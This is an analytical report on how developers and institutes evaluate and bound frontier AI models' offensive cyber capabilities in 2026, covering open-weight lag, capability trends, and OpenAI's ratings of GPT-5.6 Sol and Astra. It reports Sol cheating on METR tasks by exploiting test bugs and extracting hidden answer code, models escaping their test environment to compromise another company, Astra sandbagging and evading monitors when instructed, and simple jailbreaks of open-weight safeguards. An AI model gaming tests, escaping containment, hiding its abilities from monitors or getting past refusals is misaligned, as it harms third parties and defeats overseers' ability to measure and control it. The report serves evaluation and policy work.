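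Chance cannot explain the gap in exploitation. By the rule of three, Kimi K3's 41 failures to get full control put its success rate on similar tasks below about 7%, while the American models succeeded on nearly half. The completed runs of The Last Ones are weaker evidence. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the ranges overlap. The average step reached is more useful because it includes every run, even the failures.

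UK AISI and CAISI also placed the models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. If one model is *d* points above another, its odds of solving a task are higher by a factor of

*10^(d/400)*

If the weaker model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 400 points ahead would succeed about ten times in eleven. Kimi K3's error bar on this scale is wider than the other models' because its position rests on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run. A single scale also assumes that a model's skills rise and fall together, which Kimi K3's uneven results give reason to doubt.

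The institutes called their results preliminary, but the results are still good evidence that Kimi K3 was well below the strongest models of July 2026, because the gap was large on both tests.

### How many months behind

Evaluators can express the same kind of comparison as a gap in time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched each of two open-weight models with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

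AISI tested models on 70 of its short cyber tasks, which ranged from problems for a technical non-expert to those for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

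A small token budget could have hidden a larger gap, so AISI repeated the short-task comparison with 50 million tokens and a fuller set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model matched the same closed model as before. AISI treats the figure from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

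Other evaluators have found similar lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches that model's cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at the newer GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index that combines many cyber benchmarks. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the cyber gap had broadly held.

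| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index, in Barry | The closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
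| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months, or 5 from the release of its parameters |

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even while their lag behind closed models stays the same. In July, the best open-weight models matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and by December one of them matched Mythos Preview's successor. The lag is also a poor measure of how much stronger the closed models are at a given moment. A few months can separate a model that always fails a test from one that always succeeds, as AISI saw with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

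Price can matter as much as ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer could truthfully say that a cheap model is no more capable than an older one, even though the cheap model would let criminals attack far more targets.

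### Why safeguards do not count

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban users. These measures all depend on controlling access, which the company can no longer do once it publishes the parameters. Training to refuse harmful requests remains in copies of the model, but AISI notes that anyone with the parameters can often reverse it easily.

Many open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time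 in simulated tests, and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so the contrast needs outside confirmation. The finding about GLM-5.3 fits what others found in its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

An upper bound on an open-weight model therefore has to describe the model without its safeguards. The models it is compared with should be in the form that attackers can get. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, which the public could not do, so comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, which it beat on both tests, better shows what attackers gained from Kimi K3. If attackers could reliably get past a closed model's safeguards, that model would count as available too, and the gain from Kimi K3 would be smaller.

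A developer can remove a skill from the model itself rather than add a safeguard. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured that model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the parameters. Such a reduction could count towards a bound if it is hard to undo, which evaluators would have to test by retraining the model and measuring how much of the skill comes back. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three ranges, which shows that the reduced model was still a capable attacker. This doesn't settle whether the reduction worked, because an agent can get through a network without writing difficult exploits.

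### Bounds from a trend

Evaluators can also compare a model with the trend of earlier models. If each new model has been somewhat better than the last, the next one will probably not be far above the trend. This bound requires few or no tests of the new model, but it assumes that progress continues at about the same pace.

The usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To find it, evaluators estimate how long each task would take an expert and measure how the model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter success rate of 80%. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

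If the horizon is *H₀* now and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)*

AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon a year later would be about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second, so three months of new data roughly doubled the forecast. At the faster rate, if open-weight models lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, they can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long.

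The 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. A model that never fails the longest tasks has no measurable horizon, so the upper ends of AISI's error bars became very large. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it knows is low, because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what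 an attacker with a larger token budget could do. AISI says its curve is not a prediction or a law.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the trend had to stand in for a measurement. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, not hacking, to judge whether it could automate AI research. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow, and in one case it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

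| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The interval around 71 hours runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The lowest estimate, though apparently precise, assumes that Sol could not have honestly solved any of the tasks on which it cheated, and someone who wants an upper bound cannot assume that.

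METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

That judgement was reasonable, and METR was open about how it reached it. But evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, and the trend itself cannot show that. The other benchmarks could, but they came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

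### Mythos Preview as a test of the method

Two months earlier, Mythos Preview had shown how far a model can depart from a trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into one index and fitted a line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

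A developer who used that line in March 2026 to bound the next model would have expected models to reach Mythos Preview's level in about November. A safety margin of six months would probably have been too small. Mythos Preview also nearly saturated several of the tests most likely to reveal such a jump. Evaluators are most tempted to rely on a trend when their tests are saturated, but tests can become saturated because a model has just broken the trend.

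The size of the jump depends on some judgement about the benchmarks. For example, ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI privately that only about 60 to 70% of the flaws allow full control of the program, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It reports similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was, because no unsaturated public benchmark measured it. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search.

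The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools. Other partners were more impressed, and Epoch AI thinks the clearest gains in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

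If the sceptics are right about discovery, Mythos Preview added little to what models could already find. The earlier models would then have been better at finding flaws than most people assumed at their release.

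## Deciding when the capability cannot be ruled out

Comparisons and trends can leave a developer unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, but the developer still has to choose safeguards for the model. OpenAI faced this choice several times in 2026 and published its reasons, so its ratings are a useful test of how reliable claims of absence are.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion on cyber capability |
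|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, the first model at that level |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) | High, not Critical |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High, not Critical |
| 6 August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | High, not Critical |
| 7 August | Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical |

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the three GPT-5.6 models, describes two tests for the High threshold. Sol, the strongest of the three models, scored 96.7% on the first, a set of 63 capture-the-flag puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. The second, CVE-Bench, requires a model to find and exploit flaws in real web applications without seeing their code. These tests could show that the models had reached High, but a nearly perfect score on them doesn't show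 how much further a model can go.

OpenAI listed only one test for Critical, called VulnLMP. In it, Sol searched widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, for unknown flaws. It had the source code, a large computing budget and a scaffold that could pursue many lines of investigation at once. OpenAI treated a crash as only a lead, and an exploit had to pass checks that the model did not control to count as a success.

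Sol worked for days at a time and found credible memory errors. In some cases it gained partial control of the program, and it got further with one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only turned into a crash. But it never independently produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the main problem was judgement, because Sol searched widely but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue further. OpenAI also applied the result to Terra and Luna, since they had done worse than Sol on the puzzles.

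VulnLMP was a serious test. It used real targets and a large budget, and Sol failed even though people supervised and redirected its work. But OpenAI did not report that any person or model had ever succeeded at VulnLMP, so the test had no published positive control. OpenAI also did not say how many runs it made, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on Sol's success rate.

VulnLMP also covers only one of the two conditions for Critical, the ability to develop exploits. The other is the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, and the best evidence on that came from outside OpenAI. AISI found that Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. On Doing Life, another range of similar difficulty, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. Ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. AISI concluded that Sol could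 attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

OpenAI had worded the claim more carefully in June, when it said that Sol had not produced a full exploit for Chromium or Firefox "under the conditions tested". It added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

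### New flaws in real products

Irregular tested Sol on FrontierCyber without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for the public version. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. It found zero-days in a widely used database server and in several current phone models, including phones with the latest security updates. Irregular estimated that an experienced professional would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw.

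This is consistent with OpenAI's rating. A model that can find and exploit flaws that matter in practice fits the definition of High, while Critical requires success against many hardened critical systems. Sol solved 5 of 44 Easy challenges, 10 of 77 Medium, 4 of 67 Hard and none of the 9 Elite ones. Irregular also judged it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

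Still, the finding makes the rating look less certain. Many people would call a fully updated phone from a major manufacturer a hardened system. If so, Sol had already met part of the Critical definition, and the rating depended on how many such systems count as "many". Irregular pointed out that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaw. That suggests Sol was not much more capable than GPT-5.5, but it does not show that OpenAI rated either model correctly.

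Irregular changed its challenge suite between July, when Sol solved about 10% of the challenges, and September, when it retested Sol alongside Astra. On the September suite, Sol solved 15% of the challenges and Astra solved 38%, about two and a half times as many. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's July score would inflate that ratio to about four.

### What the July incident implied

In July 2026, models undergoing cyber evaluation at OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left their test environment and compromised another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several people who thought the models had reached Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said this was the plain reading of the definition, but noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree.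 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

A success outside a planned test is still a lower bound on what the models can do. This one is hard to attribute to Sol because a more capable unreleased model also took part. A single incident also cannot show that a model can break into "many" hardened systems. But the condition about novel attacks, for which OpenAI had listed no test of its own, doesn't include the word "many", so one attack could meet it if the strategy was new and the target was hardened.

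The incident therefore gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider the July rating and explain the result, though it did not prove the rating wrong. A statement that a model was "unable" to do something in testing should carry less weight once the model has helped do something similar elsewhere.

On 6 August OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna and again rated them below Critical. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the update, it justified the rating by saying that they performed similarly to the July models. This bounds the new models' capabilities by comparison, so if the July rating was wrong, the August one probably was too. OpenAI again listed VulnLMP as its test for Critical but reported no new result from it. It tested nearly final versions and added no training meant to improve cyber skills before the release.

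The August report's results on small cyber ranges show how easily one can misread a failure. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each scenario and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. The updated Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios, while the older GPT-5.5 passed 12 of 13. Sol failed one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex, from February's generation of models, had passed. Sixteen failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%, so Sol may have been unlucky, or it may have taken a worse approach than the older models.

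OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July incident. OpenAI may well be right, but containing Sol doesn't change what it can do without those safeguards. The finding also offers little reassurance about evaluations run with safeguards off, where the test environment has to contain a model that might be more capable than the evaluators expect.

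### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused some internal work, began monitoring Astra wherever the model could use tools, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

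After the July incident, OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but memory had probably inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. On OpenAI's newer set of 20 flaws, all published after Astra's training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze.

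The fall from 100% to 39.0% probably overstates the effect of memory, because OpenAI seems to have scored the two tests differently. The public test score combines the best results from five attempts at each flaw and includes credit for partial progress. For the newer set, OpenAI reported how often each model gained full control. Comparing Astra and Sol on the newer set is more useful, since neither model is likely to have seen the answers. However, 20 flaws is a small sample.

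In another test, OpenAI asked the models to break the kinds of software it uses in its own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days.

The strongest evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and allowed it to run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or direct its approach. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit for a hardened browser. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and gained full privileges within 12 hours.

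These successes should carry more weight than Astra's failures on Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which used different targets and a different setup. If OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's tests, it might have had a plausible argument that Astra was below Critical.

It is unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems, and OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading. AISI's later results on Zero Energy supported the rating, particularly on novel attacks.

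OpenAI had retired VulnLMP by then and reported no Astra result for it. If Astra had passed, it would have provided the positive control the test lacked and made Sol's failure better evidence of inability. OpenAI also did not report running Sol in the setup its experts used for Astra. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the difference between "unable" in July and Critical in September came from the model and how much from a better test.

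### How other ratings and restrictions work

When OpenAI gave its first High rating, to GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project said the company had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against a model that acts deceptively or works against its developer. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI was therefore relying on the claim that a second capability was absent to limit the safeguards that the High rating required. Johnson told Nolan in July that this defence no longer worked, because the models in the incident clearly could work independently for long periods.

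Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels so that it can make the decision earlier. When it tests for these thresholds, it tries to give the model the kind of scaffold that developers are likely to build around it. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated a post about its framework to add another kind of level, tracked capability levels, in some areas of risk.

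An alert lets a company act without saying that a model is dangerous, but it works only if the company reacts to it. If several models in a row set off the alert and none reaches the critical level, staff may start to treat it as routine, even though each new model is closer to that level.

A developer can also restrict a model before settling its rating. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June it released a safer version to the public, and an Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Similarly, Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to security defenders first in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presents it as Google's strongest model, with leading cybersecurity abilities.

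Restricted access reduces the risk that criminals will use a model. It does much less to reduce risks inside the company, where staff train and test the model before anyone decides who may use it. The July incident involved one model that OpenAI had not released at all.

### Should "cannot rule out" count as "has"?

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra, it started applying stronger safeguards immediately. The case for doing this as a general rule is that one mistake can cost far more than the other. Let *p* be the chance that a model has the capability, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving them off a model that needs them. Applying them is then worthwhile on average when

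*p > C / (C + L)*

If *L* is 99 times *C*, a developer should apply the safeguards whenever *p* is above 1%. The calculation is standard, but the ratio is invented. OpenAI has not published a figure, but its thresholds concern harms such as thousands of deaths, so the ratio could be very large.

Good evidence also takes time to obtain. To build its test of recent flaws, OpenAI had to wait for people to discover and publish flaws after Astra's training data ended. If a developer waits for such a test before adding safeguards, its staff will use the model without them in the meantime. For Astra, 25 days passed between the announcement and the Critical rating.

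Failed evaluations may also become harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately on evaluations and evade the monitors, the model could do so undetected. OpenAI found this only in tests where it gave those instructions, and its other tests suggested that Astra was better behaved than Sol. Even so, a poor score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can hide its abilities.

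Critics can reply that the rule keeps useful tools from defenders. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and repairing flaws than at using them in real attacks, which gave defenders a chance to fix systems first, but it warned that this chance might shrink as models improved. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies must consider the benefits to defenders, because many cyber skills serve both attack and defence. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to security. At first it opened advanced cyber uses only to a small group of testers.

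Giving defenders special access reduces this drawback. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, describes a model for vetted defenders that completed 95% of advanced cyber requests, far more than the standard Sol, and that OpenAI still rated High. But vetting tends to favour organisations that already have security staff. The programmer who maintains the library's website may never apply, even though a model could find flaws like the missing check on that site. Attackers can use open-weight models without applying for access.

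Another objection is that the rule may eventually cover every model. No test brings *p* down to zero, so the rating might no longer distinguish the models that need the most care. Stating how much doubt is acceptable would help, because *p* could still fall below a limit of, say, 1% for a small model that fails easy tests that many other solvers pass. But *p* is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the strongest models all really reach Critical, the rule is working as intended, and developers need finer distinctions above that level.

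Companies also worry about acting alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in its revised policy that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world could become less safe. This objection is stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out Critical.

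The Astra case supports the rule, because the precaution was fairly brief and later evidence confirmed it was needed, but one case can't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm. A developer can limit the harm from false alarms by treating a precautionary rating as provisional. OpenAI does this in biology, where it rated Astra High as a precaution and said laboratory studies might later change the conclusion. Applying safeguards when serious doubt first appears seems reasonable, as long as the developer says what evidence would justify removing them.

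### What a published claim has to disclose

OpenAI has described similar evidence in opposite terms. In August it said it tested the updated GPT-5.6 models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". In September it called Astra's evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because other prompts, scaffolds or training might reveal greater capabilities. The September wording is correct, because testing at maximum effort removes only one of the possible reasons for a low score.

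Readers can judge a claim of absence only if they know what the developer tried. The cyber sections of the two system cards give some of this information about each model's most demanding test:

| What readers need | GPT-5.6 Sol on VulnLMP | Astra in the expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | "High" computing and runs of several days; no token or dollar total | 41 hours in all on the browser, up to 12 on the operating system; no token or dollar total |
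| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scaffold | Described in general terms | OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold, up to 64 helper agents |
| Human help | People supervised and redirected the work | Supervision for safety and checking only |
| Safeguards during the test | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expiry date | None | None |

The gaps matter more for Sol than for Astra. Readers can learn a good deal from Astra's success without knowing how many attempts it took, but they can conclude little from Sol's failure without knowing whether it followed 3 runs or 300.

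Refusals show why safeguards need to be reported separately. On one of Astra's biology tests, the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals this way overstates the model's ability, but overstating it is better than understating it when claiming that a capability is absent.

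A claim should also come with an expiry date or a list of events that require a new test. Obvious examples are further training, a better scaffold, and a large cut in price. New information about the target can matter just as much. In one of Irregular's tests, a program's developers had published a repair in their public code 55 minutes before Sol started. Sol noticed the repair, worked out what it fixed, and broke the unrepaired version about five hours after the repair appeared. Users received the fix four days later. If the test had run a day earlier, Sol might have failed, and evaluators could have recorded an inability that was about to end.

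Some details should stay private. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke because publishing them could have helped attackers before the maintainers fixed the flaws. A developer can publish the number of attempts, the budget and the state of the safeguards with much less risk and without naming a target.

US state laws require part of this openness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in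 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws make a company's own ratings matter more. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project called the release of GPT-5.3-Codex a potential violation of SB 53, because OpenAI had allegedly not applied the safeguards its framework required for models rated High. If a rating can create legal duties, a company has a reason to keep its thresholds vague and its ratings low. Publishing a framework does little to prevent this, since a company can publish one in full without saying how many attempts a rating is based on. Independent auditors could check the number if they were allowed to read the records of the runs, including the parts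 too dangerous to publish.
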